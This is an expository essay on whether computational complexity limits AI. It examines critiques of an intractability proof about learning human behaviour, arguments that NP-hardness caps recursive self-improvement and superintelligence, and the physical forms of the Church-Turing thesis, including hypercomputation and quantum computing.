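Guerzhoy leaves open whether someone could repair the proof, but he describes three barriers. The most basic is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and nobody has one. The proof would have to show that the distribution of this behaviour is complicated in a way that defeats every fast learner, not just that it is complicated.

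Even an exact description of how people behave wouldn't be enough for the proof, because complexity theory deals with problems that have unlimited numbers of inputs. If a single program generates human behaviour in situations of every length, a very fast "learning method" is to ignore the examples and print that program. This method exists even if nobody knows what that program is. A proof would therefore have to specify a family of possible human-like distributions, such as the ways people might behave after every possible upbringing, and show that no fast method can learn them all.

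Another approach would be to look for something unlearnable within human behaviour. People can follow almost any set of instructions, including those for a cipher, and nobody can learn to predict the output of a good cipher without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People have limited working memory, so they would need pen and paper to work through a cipher, and learning may become much easier if the examples include what they write down along the way. If the examples leave out those steps and the key, the task becomes impossible for an uninteresting reason, and other people couldn't do it either. People may also mostly use known procedures rather than arbitrary ones, and a learner could use computer code for those procedures if its training data included it. Repairing the proof this way requires finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable and that a human-like AI would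 need.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the examples equally well. Every learner needs such a bias. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels for seven of the eight possible three-bit strings. Two labellings fit what it has seen, one for each possible label of the last string. If all labellings are equally likely, no learner can do better than a coin flip on that string. The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this, showing that no learner beats any other on average over all possible patterns.

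Real data are not spread evenly over all possible patterns, so some biases work much better than others. A convolutional neural network, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so once it can detect an edge in one corner, it can detect edges everywhere. This bias suits photographs but would suit a table of random numbers poorly. To cover learners with every possible bias, a valid intractability proof would have to use the structure of human behaviour and show that no bias exploits it well enough.

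Guerzhoy concedes that he hasn't shown human-like behaviour to be learnable, and that people may never find the right bias for learning it. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

They go further and argue that anyone who says machine learning is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure that provably finds a human-like program. The theorem is a problem for people who think enough data and computing will uncover the program behind any pattern. Someone who expects success with human behaviour therefore has to rely on something particular about it. But that expectation can rest on good evidence without a proof, just as engineers could reasonably expect neural networks to improve at recognising photographs without being able to prove it.

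*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) treats learnability as central to many other criticisms of language models. For example, Yann LeCun has argued that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works. Large neural networks can in principle represent such a model, so Guerzhoy reads LeCun's argument as a doubt about whether they can learn it from text.

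### The limit on the program's length

The theorem also depends heavily on K. In Hirahara's proof, whenever a perfect program exists, it computes a parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain positions in x are 1.

Parity functions are easy to learn with the right method, because each example gives an equation. Suppose the input x has three bits and the hidden function uses the first and third. The example 100, with output 1, shows that the first position counts. The example 110, also with output 1, shows that the second doesn't, because otherwise the two ones would cancel. The example 011, with output 1, then shows that the third does. According to *The subset parity learning problem*, a learner who sees the outputs for 2n random n-bit inputs can almost always identify the hidden function, in a number of steps that grows no faster than n^3. For 100 positions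 this means 200 examples and on the order of a million steps, although there are 2^100 possible functions. Ordinary neural network training, which works by small improvements, usually fails on parities of many positions, because getting most of the positions right barely improves the output. Whether learning parities is feasible therefore depends on the learner's bias.

Hirahara notes that one can easily find a function that fits the examples in his proof by solving equations like these. The NP-hard problem is to determine whether a sufficiently short program could compute such a function. A program can record which of the n positions count with one bit per position, plus a short fixed set of instructions. If k were large enough for such a program, one could solve Perfect-vs-Chance on Hirahara's distributions by working out the equations and testing the answer on fresh pairs. In the hard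 cases, k must therefore be less than about n, which means Ingenia has to fit her program into less space than it takes to describe a single situation.

Real developers don't have this problem. A neural network with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits, while a text of 100,000 words takes up about five million bits. Developers may want a small network to save money, but they don't need one close to the shortest possible program.

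Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Ingenia bought more memory, she would face the same problem with a larger K. This is true of the problem as they define it. But on Hirahara's distributions, the hard cases for a larger K also have longer situations, so the program still has to be shorter than a single situation. His theorem shows that the problem stays hard even if the learner's program may be longer than the perfect one by a factor that grows with n, though more slowly than any fixed power of n. A real engineer could accept a program a thousand times longer than necessary, or n times longer, and the proof doesn't cover a limit of n times the shortest length.

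### Older results on the hardness of learning

Learning theorists have long known that requiring the answer to take a particular form can make learning hard. They call learning proper if the learner's answer must have the same form as the hidden rule, and improper if the answer can be any fast program. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. The same paper describes a case in which training becomes easier with a more powerful network. A proof that small networks are hard to train therefore doesn't show that large ones are hard to train on the same task.

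Logical rules provide a simpler example. Suppose a rule has two groups of conditions, and an item qualifies if it meets every condition in at least one group. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that learning such rules is NP-hard if the learner's answer must also have two groups. But one can rewrite each rule in a longer form. For example, "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)".

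Rules of this longer type are easy to learn. With 100 yes-or-no variables, only about 20,000 conditions mention at most two of them, such as "a or c" or "a or not d". The learner begins with all of these conditions and crosses out any that a qualifying item violates. Given enough examples, the remaining conditions make accurate predictions. The learner can use this fast method because it gives up the short form of the rule, but K rules this out for Ingenia.

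Lifting the length limit still wouldn't make everything learnable. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that if certain codes are secure, no fast method can learn every pattern that a reasonably small program produces, even when its answer can take any form (improper learning). In a public-key code such as RSA, anyone can encrypt messages, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt them. An eavesdropper could encrypt many messages and give a learning method both the originals and the encrypted versions. If the method learned to recover even one bit of the original noticeably better than chance, it would break the code.

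One could use this to prove a version of the Ingenia theorem with a much looser limit on length. That would answer the worry about K but not Guerzhoy's main objection, because the distributions would again have little to do with people. They are hard to learn because cryptographers designed them to hide the pattern, and people can't crack RSA from examples either.

Such a theorem would also need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which doesn't obviously imply that secure codes exist. To explain why P ≠ NP alone may not be enough, Hirahara cites Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, who showed that a broad class of reductions can't establish the NP-hardness of improper learning unless a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is false.

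A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* constructs powerful learning methods that would work if no one-way functions existed. Pessiland is a hypothetical world without one-way functions where NP problems are still hard on average. Their *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* shows that NP problems are hard on average exactly when it is hard, on average, to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits the data about as well as possible. A learner in Pessiland could therefore make good predictions without being able to tell how short a program would have sufficed. This is another reason not to equate the difficulty of finding a short program with the difficulty of learning to behave like a person.

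### Theorising about minds

Some of the same researchers have applied this kind of reasoning to their own field. In *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), Rich, de Haan and colleagues consider scientists who try to infer from behaviour what mental process could have produced it. The philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy summarises the result in *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025). Even with perfect data, the inference is uncomputable if theories can have any length. If their length is limited, it is computable but NP-hard, even when the mind in question computes only tractable functions.

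Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate cognitive science, but not that it is hopeless. They think scientists have to proceed slowly by proposing theories, working out their consequences and revising them. But if studying actual people, rather than every conceivable mind, lets scientists make progress on an inference that is intractable in general, engineers may be able to make progress for the same reason. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that scientists accept partial and provisional theories, whereas AI companies promise a complete human-level system. That is a fair criticism of some companies' promises, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to the systems they build.

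## The argument that hard problems limit AI beyond the human level

Some writers argue that even if engineers built a machine that thinks as well as a person, it couldn't improve much further, because the problems that matter get harder faster than the machine gets smarter. The novelist Ramez Naam made this case in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, the first of his two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a more intelligent one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people.

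### Naam's example

Naam uses computational chemistry as his model of a hard problem. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult. How much the extra computing helps depends on how fast the computation required grows with the size of the molecule. If it grows with the square of the size, as it does for the fastest and least accurate methods, a trillion times more computing can handle a molecule a million times larger. If it doubles with each added particle, the same increase can handle only about 40 more particles.

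Designing minds might be similar. Suppose that designing a mind of level N takes N^2 units of work, and that a designer of level L does L units in a given period. A designer of level 2 does two units, which is enough to design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41. This is roughly 70% of the designer's level, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

But Naam assumes that this AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. By the same rule, a team of level 1 could have designed only a mind of level 1. If the team produced a mind of level 2, it must have done four units of work. With the same time and tools, an AI twice as capable would do eight units, enough to design a mind of level √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% above its own level. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that an AI could always "design" its equal by copying itself.

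Naam's second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, gives a better version of the argument, based on a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart. It assumes that a designer of level 1 can create a mind of level 2. If the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its level, and every generation has the same time and computing power, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4 but never reaching it. Naam reports that almost any rate of growth faster than linear in intelligence leads to a ceiling of this kind.

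One of the two assumptions behind the ceiling is that each generation designs its successor from scratch. If each generation could instead improve its own design and do only the additional work, the levels would be 1, 2, 3.46 and 5.09, and later gains would approach two levels per period, with no ceiling.

The more important assumption is that computing resources are fixed. Naam says that his curves leave out general hardware improvement over time, although they include any hardware the AI designs for itself. If the available computing doubled every period, the same quadratic rule would give levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8, even if each design started from scratch. If designing a mind of level N took 2^N units instead, growth would eventually slow to little more than one level per period.

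Nobody has a unit of intelligence or has measured how the difficulty of designing minds grows, so the choice between N^2 and 2^N is a guess. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely. A ceiling can also be well above the human level. In the quadratic example, it is four times the level of the entire team that built the first AI. Gwern points out that I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who made the idea of an intelligence explosion famous, claimed only that growth would end far above the human level, not that it would continue for ever.

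### Limits that apply to people too

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has made a related argument about jobs. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he thinks people who work on such problems never need to worry about running out of work. He also expects that, for the foreseeable future, machines will be unable to do many tasks that people find basic, such as reading body language.

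The proofs don't support this division of labour, because they apply to people as well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly brains too. A machine could surpass people without solving arbitrary NP-hard problems quickly, as long as its imperfect shortcuts were better than ours. Machines already play chess and Go better than people, as Myhrvold mentions, even though the general versions of both games are NP-hard.

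### The argument step by step

Gwern reconstructs the reasoning behind such claims roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
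6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all AIs together.

If the premises are true, AI can't change the world much. Gwern accepts that the argument is valid but considers each of the first five premises doubtful or false.

Gwern objects to the first two premises because a real agent often doesn't need the exact, guaranteed answers that hardness proofs are about. It can use randomness, for example. A standard randomised test for whether a number is prime wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. The chance that a composite number passes 50 independent runs is below one in 10^30, far smaller than the chance of a hardware fault. Randomness probably doesn't make NP-hard problems easy, but an agent can also change the task. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on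 the floor.

The hardness of these problems also rests on unproved assumptions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis implies, for example, that no method solves every SAT formula with n variables in 2^√n steps. Even if a refutation survived checking, P could still differ from NP, and SAT could still be impractical in the worst case, since a method that took 2^√n steps would need 2^100 steps for 10,000 variables.

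### What solvers can do

The travelling salesman problem provides some of the best evidence against the first two premises. William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that no shorter one exists. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, so no method that tried them one at a time could have finished.

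Programs avoid this by first solving an easier problem, in which a tour may use fractions of a link between two cities as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. Every real tour satisfies this rule, so the easier problem's shortest solution can't be longer than the shortest real tour. The program then adds more rules that all real tours satisfy, which raises this lower limit. If the limit equals the length of a real tour, that tour is optimal. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into cases and repeats the process.

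The same method shows how close a tour is to the shortest one, even when nobody can find the shortest. For a world map of 1,904,711 cities and towns, Gwern reports a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Both maps have a helpful structure because their distances come from real positions. If distances can be arbitrary, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a tour within a hundred times the shortest length.

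Engineers also routinely use SAT solvers in computer security, theorem proving and software checking. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planner turned a satellite-scheduling problem into a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses and solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The planner never had to undo a choice, so this formula was easy despite its size. A SAT formula for recovering the key of a modern cipher has far fewer variables, but no known solver can solve it in a realistic time.

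These programs refute the claim that NP-hard problems can be solved only for small inputs, but they don't show what share of the tasks that would matter to a superhuman AI are like the satellite schedule rather than the cipher.

### Small advantages and large effects

Gwern disputes the third premise, arguing that two agents can face the same kind of exponential growth and still differ greatly in what they can solve. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, although this adds only about ten variables to the largest problem it can solve in a given time if the running time grows as 2^n.

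A better method can help much more, even if it still takes exponential time. With a budget of 10^18 steps, an agent whose method takes 2^n steps can solve problems of size 60, while one whose method takes 1.1^n steps can reach size 435. An agent can also buy more computers, and humanity is nowhere near using all the energy and materials available on Earth.

The fourth and fifth premises are about rewards, which are outside the scope of complexity theory. In a race, winning by a fraction of a second is enough. Gwern's commercial example is a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes, in an industry where profits are only a few per cent of revenue. Small advantages also accumulate. If a project needs 100 correct decisions in a row, raising an agent's accuracy on each decision from 98% to 99% raises its chance of success from about 13% to about 37%.

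These examples show that small advantages can matter greatly, but not that they usually do. A slightly better route planner may let a company beat rivals that have the same trucks and prices, but it may make no difference to a company that is short of drivers.

### Diminishing returns without complexity theory

The strongest current version of Naam's argument relies on the history of research rather than NP-hardness. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

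He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing produced at best linear gains in performance in board games, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. But whether a gain is linear depends partly on the unit. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds.

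Bottlenecks are another of his reasons for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Better thinking can't entirely remove the time it takes to build factories and run experiments.

Genewein and colleagues discuss the same difficulty and reach a more open conclusion. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They also estimate that the effective computing available for AI grows about tenfold a year, through better hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that rate, after little more than a year, 18 times as many artificial researchers would cost the same as the original number.

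Investment can't grow that fast forever, and without that growth the same increase would take about two years. Gains in algorithmic efficiency also come from research, so they may slow for the reason Thorstad gives. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether automation will outpace the growing difficulty.

Thorstad disputes the prediction that sustained, explosive growth will take machines several orders of magnitude beyond people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and his argument does not rule out machines that surpass people steadily over decades.

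### Finding proofs

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, apply complexity theory to one valuable task, settling open questions in mathematics. They argue that AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs. Their first premise is that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that its difficulty is accurately measured by how hard it is to decide whether a given statement follows from a given set of axioms. The second is that this decision problem has very high complexity for the axioms mathematicians actually use. The third is that no hardware we can build and use will decide arbitrary instances of such a problem.

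The second premise is well established. A program can list every possible proof, so it will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the program may search forever. A method that could always determine whether a statement has a proof could also determine whether any given program stops, by checking whether "this program stops" is provable. That check would work because a record of a program's steps proves that it stops when it does, and sound axioms never prove that it stops when it doesn't. Since no general method can determine whether programs stop, none can decide provability. Limiting the length of the proof makes the problem computable, but it is then NP-complete if the permitted length counts towards the problem's size.

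Dean and Naibo answer several objections to the first premise. One is that mathematicians rarely write fully formal proofs, but finding the idea for a proof is usually harder than formalizing it. Another is that some philosophers distinguish truth from provability, but deciding whether an arbitrary statement is true is typically even harder than deciding whether it is provable.

They take another objection more seriously. The questions that mathematicians choose to study may be easier, or harder, than arbitrary statements. Testing whether a number is prime, for example, is much easier for numbers of the form 2^m − 1, for which a special method exists. Guerzhoy found the same gap in the proof about learning.

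The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. A machine that could settle in a day questions that take mathematicians a decade would make mathematics much easier, even though it still couldn't decide every statement. Dean and Naibo hold that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people, so their argument doesn't imply that machines will be worse at it than mathematicians. They also describe the automated successes known in 2024 as brute-force searches for results of low logical complexity. That description needs to be tested again now that AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

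### Predicting an unpredictable world

An AI might also gain little from extra intelligence because the world is hard to predict. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses versions of this argument by Monica Anderson, Neil Lawrence and Frank Martela. The number of possible futures grows exponentially as one looks further ahead, and small errors in the starting information grow too.

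Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. To forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, forecasters need starting measurements 32 times as precise. If halving the error requires twice as many measuring points in each of three dimensions, they need about 33,000 times as many points. An AI that reasons better than people would still need those measurements to forecast that far ahead.

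Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, whose best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of these "superforecasters" spent only a few hours a day on their predictions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more possibilities than everyone else. This is good evidence that typical forecasters are well below the limit, but it can't show how far below it the best ones are, and Sotala says the size of an AI's advantage is unclear.

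How predictable something is also depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Slightly better predictions can help an agent even in uncertain fields, as skilled poker players benefit from them without knowing the next card. Superforecasters couldn't foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but according to Sotala they could predict some consequences of such events, including whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action.

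### How much room there is above people

The argument supports only the conclusion that no machine, however intelligent, is likely to solve every NP-hard problem quickly. How far a machine can surpass people on a particular task depends on how close people are to the best possible result and how difficult each further improvement is. For the world tour, people using ordinary computers have already found a route that a superintelligence could shorten by less than 0.05%. In drug design, nobody knows what the best possible result is, so nobody knows how much a machine could improve on what people have achieved.

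Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the theoretical limits they list, which include complexity, the speed of light and the energy needed for computation. These limits would apply to any superintelligence, but it is hard to work out from them whether it could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. They also consider millions of human-level AIs working together at high speed, which they think would amount to superintelligence even if no single one surpassed a person. A millionfold increase in computing barely extends an exhaustive search, but a million more competent researchers could run many projects that don't depend on one.

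## The physical forms of the Church-Turing thesis and the support for each

Anyone who argues that computers can simulate the brain because it is a physical system needs a premise about physics. People often call this premise the Church-Turing thesis, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing never proposed it; their 1936 thesis was about people doing arithmetic.

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by rote with pencil and paper. Church and Turing claimed, in effect, that a Turing machine can compute every function such a clerk could compute by following rules, given unlimited time and paper. Turing argued for this by listing the clerk's limits. She can see only a limited number of squares of the page at once, changes at most one symbol in each simple operation, and has a finite number of states of mind. Her next step depends only on her state of mind and the symbols in front of her.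 A Turing machine can copy each of her steps, so it can compute whatever she can.

These limits don't apply to everything in nature. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, describe a parallel machine that changes any number of symbols at once. A waterfall doesn't follow written rules. The 1936 thesis could therefore be true even if some physical process were uncomputable. It also leaves open how brains work, since a brain might do things its owner couldn't do by following rules on paper. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines the best-known arguments from the thesis to the claim that computation explains the mind, and concludes that they are unsound.

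### Four physical theses

*The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) distinguishes modest from bold versions of the physical claim. The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. It covers all future computers, whatever they are made of, but not physical systems that don't compute, such as waterfalls. Aaronson, in *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, calls a claim of this kind falsifiable, because building a machine that computes something a Turing machine can't would refute it.

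The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Simulating a system here means calculating approximately what it does, as a weather model does for the atmosphere. The bold thesis is the strong physical Church-Turing thesis read as a claim about computability. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed versions of it in 1985.

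Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, add a super-bold thesis that a Turing machine can answer every question about the behaviour of any physical system. If the bold thesis is true, a program can calculate where the planets will be on any date. It might still be impossible to compute whether the planets will stay within some distance of each other for ever, because that question covers infinitely many dates. Similarly, a program can simulate any Turing machine step by step but can't always determine whether that machine will ever stop.

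The extended thesis concerns speed. Computer scientists usually state it as the claim that a Turing machine that can flip coins can efficiently simulate any reasonable model of computation, where "reasonable" roughly means that the model describes a machine someone could in principle build. This is narrower than the efficiency reading, which covers all physical processes.

The super-bold thesis entails the bold thesis, which entails the modest one. The efficiency reading also entails the bold thesis, because a simulation with a limited slowdown is still a simulation. The bold thesis doesn't entail the efficiency reading, since a process could be computable but take exponentially long to simulate.

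The "strong Church-Turing thesis" can refer to a claim about computability or one about efficiency. Copeland and Shagrir use "strong" for the super-bold thesis, which is about computability, while Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani call the efficiency claim a "modern strengthening" of the original thesis. Readers need to check which claim a writer means, because evidence for one may not support the other.

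### Gandy's theorem

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy tried to extend Turing's analysis of what human clerks can compute to machines. He proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever a broad class of machines can compute. These machines move through separate states, and each state determines the next. Gandy's physical assumptions were that a machine's parts have some minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light.

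Together these limit how much of the machine can affect any one part in a single step. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If each step lasts a nanosecond and each part is a cube at least a millimetre wide, at most about 110 million parts are close enough to affect a given one. Gandy also assumed limits on how many types of part a machine has and how complex the structure of its states can be.

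John Conway's Game of Life is a simple example. It has a grid of cells, each on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Nine cells have 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of states, so a short table covers every case. All the cells change at once, however large the grid is. A Turing machine can't do that, but it can go through the cells one at a time, look up each result in the table and write the new grid on a fresh stretch of tape. This takes longer but produces the same grid.

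Gandy deliberately excluded analogue machines, as well as Newtonian machines with arbitrarily fast messengers or arbitrarily long rigid rods. His theorem also doesn't directly cover machines that use chance. Copeland and colleagues point out that Gandy also tacitly assumed that each state of a machine follows from the one immediately before it. A proposed computer that uses a black hole violates this assumption but stays within both of Gandy's physical limits.

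### Continuous quantities

Most current physics uses continuous quantities, such as position and velocity, so Gandy's theorem isn't enough to establish the bold thesis. An exact position may need infinitely many digits, and for most real numbers no Turing machine can produce those digits, because there are far more real numbers than Turing machines. Deutsch noted that continuous classical systems would therefore refute the thesis if it required perfect simulation.

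The bold thesis requires only approximation, which avoids this problem. To add two numbers to within 0.001, one needs to know each only to within 0.0005, even if neither is computable. Roughly, a function of real numbers is computable in this sense if, for any requested output precision, a program can work out how precise the inputs must be and then calculate the output. Copeland and Shagrir report in *Physical Computability Theses* that the known laws of physics mostly lead to functions of this kind. This is the best evidence for the bold thesis.

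Chaotic systems such as the weather are not evidence against the physical Church-Turing thesis. It may be impossible to measure the starting conditions precisely enough for a long forecast, but a Turing machine can easily calculate with the extra digits that such precision requires.

### The wave equation and random sequences

A well-known exception involves the standard wave equation in three dimensions. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found starting conditions that a Turing machine can compute but that lead to behaviour no Turing machine can compute. This is possible because, when a wave converges on a point from all sides, its height there can depend on the original wave's slope, and a computable function can have a slope that isn't computable.

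The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gave two reasons to doubt that this happens in nature. The starting wave is so intricate that it is unlikely to arise naturally, and physics is only ever accurate to a few decimal places. A real sound wave also has no detail finer than the molecules that carry it. The result shows that a familiar equation can have uncomputable solutions, but nobody has shown that a real wave behaves this way.

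Genuine randomness raises a different problem. Suppose a detector beside a radioactive sample records a 1 for each second in which an atom decays and a 0 for each second in which none does. If decay is truly random, an endless record would almost certainly be uncomputable, again because there are far more possible sequences than programs. The bold thesis, read literally, would then be false.

This problem arises only if the detector can run for ever, because a program can reproduce any finite record by containing it. A Turing machine that flips coins can also produce sequences with the same statistics, which is usually all people want from a simulation of a random process.

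Copeland thinks a digital computer connected to such a detector would also refute the modest thesis, but Shagrir disagrees because he denies that the computer computes the random sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* supports Shagrir. It requires a physical computation to be repeatable and to follow a rule that a user can specify in advance, and a detector of random decays meets neither condition.

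### Computers that would exceed Turing machines

Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute. The usual target is the halting problem, determining whether any given program eventually stops. The most physically realistic proposal, by István Németi and colleagues, relies on general relativity. A computer on Earth runs the program while an observer travels into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. As she approaches its horizon, clocks on Earth run faster and faster compared with hers, so that the computer's infinite future passes in a finite time for her. If the program stops, the computer sends her a signal. If she has received nothing by a certain time, she knows the program will never stop.

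Such a machine would refute the modest, bold and super-bold theses. Gandy's theorem would not apply to it because the answer "never stops" depends on an endless series of steps without a signal, and that series has no last step from which the answer could follow.

Németi and colleagues argue that the machine doesn't conflict with any accepted scientific principle, and astronomers have good evidence that large rotating black holes exist. But nobody knows whether spacetime in our universe has the structure the machine needs. The signal would gain energy as it fell towards the observer and might destroy her. A program that runs for ever can also need unlimited memory, and so perhaps unlimited matter. A computer with any constant risk of failure will also eventually break down. Németi and colleagues have proposed solutions to several of these problems. One is to use many self-reproducing computers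 that correct one another's errors, but this probably requires even more matter.

Other designs have clearer physical flaws. A machine could carry out infinitely many steps in a finite time if it kept building smaller and faster copies of itself. Newtonian mechanics seems to allow this, but real matter consists of atoms, which limit how small the copies can get. Some neural networks could in theory compute things that no Turing machine can, but only if their connection strengths had infinitely many digits. Those digits would have to be uncomputable, so the builder would already need a hypercomputer. Tien Kieu's proposal for a quantum hypercomputer also needs infinite precision.

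### Questions without computable answers

The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, and it strongly affects the material's properties. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, from the forces between neighbouring particles, whether an arbitrary material of unlimited size has a spectral gap. They designed two-dimensional lattices whose forces encode the steps of a Turing machine, so that the existence of a gap depends on whether the machine stops. A lattice may appear to have no gap until it reaches some enormous size, and no program can compute that size.

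The result threatens only the super-bold thesis, because a Turing machine with enough time could still approximate the energies of any particular finite lattice. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their lattices are highly artificial, and they don't know whether the result extends to more natural ones.

An older example, by Cristopher Moore, uses a particle that bounces between mirrors along a path that encodes the steps of a Turing machine. No algorithm can determine in general whether the particle will ever enter a given region. But the construction needs extreme precision. Predicting the particle's position after 100 bounces to within half the width of the box requires knowing its starting position to within 2^-101 of that width. For a box a metre wide, this is about 4 × 10^-31 metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

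### Quantum computers and the efficiency reading

Quantum computing poses a more serious challenge to the classical version of the efficiency reading. In 1994, Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could factor whole numbers in polynomial time. No known factoring method for ordinary computers is that fast.

Shor's approach can factor 15 using the powers of 7. When divided by 15, these powers leave the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is four. Halfway through the period, the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can be too long for any computer to list the sequence. A quantum computer can find the period by processing many powers together in a single quantum state and using interference, in which some possibilities cancel and others reinforce each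 other. The method sometimes fails, and one then tries again with another starting number.

At least one of three things must therefore be true. Either there is a fast classical method for factoring that nobody has found, or large, reliable quantum computers are physically impossible, or the classical version of the efficiency reading is false. Nobody has ruled out the first, and even a proof that P doesn't equal NP wouldn't do so, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard. Some computer scientists favour the second and doubt that Shor's quantum computer is a physically reasonable machine.

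Quantum computers don't contradict the computability reading, because a Turing machine can simulate them. A quantum computer is made of qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. To simulate n qubits, a Turing machine can track 2^n numbers, one for each possible string of n zeros and ones. For 300 qubits it would need about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the calculation is still computable.

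The natural replacement is a quantum version of the efficiency reading, which is that a quantum computer can simulate every physical process with at most a polynomial slowdown. In 1985, Deutsch claimed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite, realisable physical system, but he didn't specify how fast. In the 1990s, Seth Lloyd showed how quantum computers could efficiently simulate many quantum systems. Physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity, so it is harder to say whether the claim also holds there. Most hardness results about thinking would still apply under the quantum version, because theorists don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either.

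### Experiments that claim a quantum advantage

Today's quantum computers make too many errors to factor numbers that classical computers can't, so experimenters have looked for any other task on which quantum computers clearly outperform classical ones. In random circuit sampling, a quantum computer applies a randomly chosen series of operations to its qubits and measures them, which gives a string of zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right probabilities. According to *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), some sampling tasks would be hard even for a classical computer with instant answers to every problem in a large family of complexity classes that includes NP. But this argument applies to ideal quantum computers, which make no errors.

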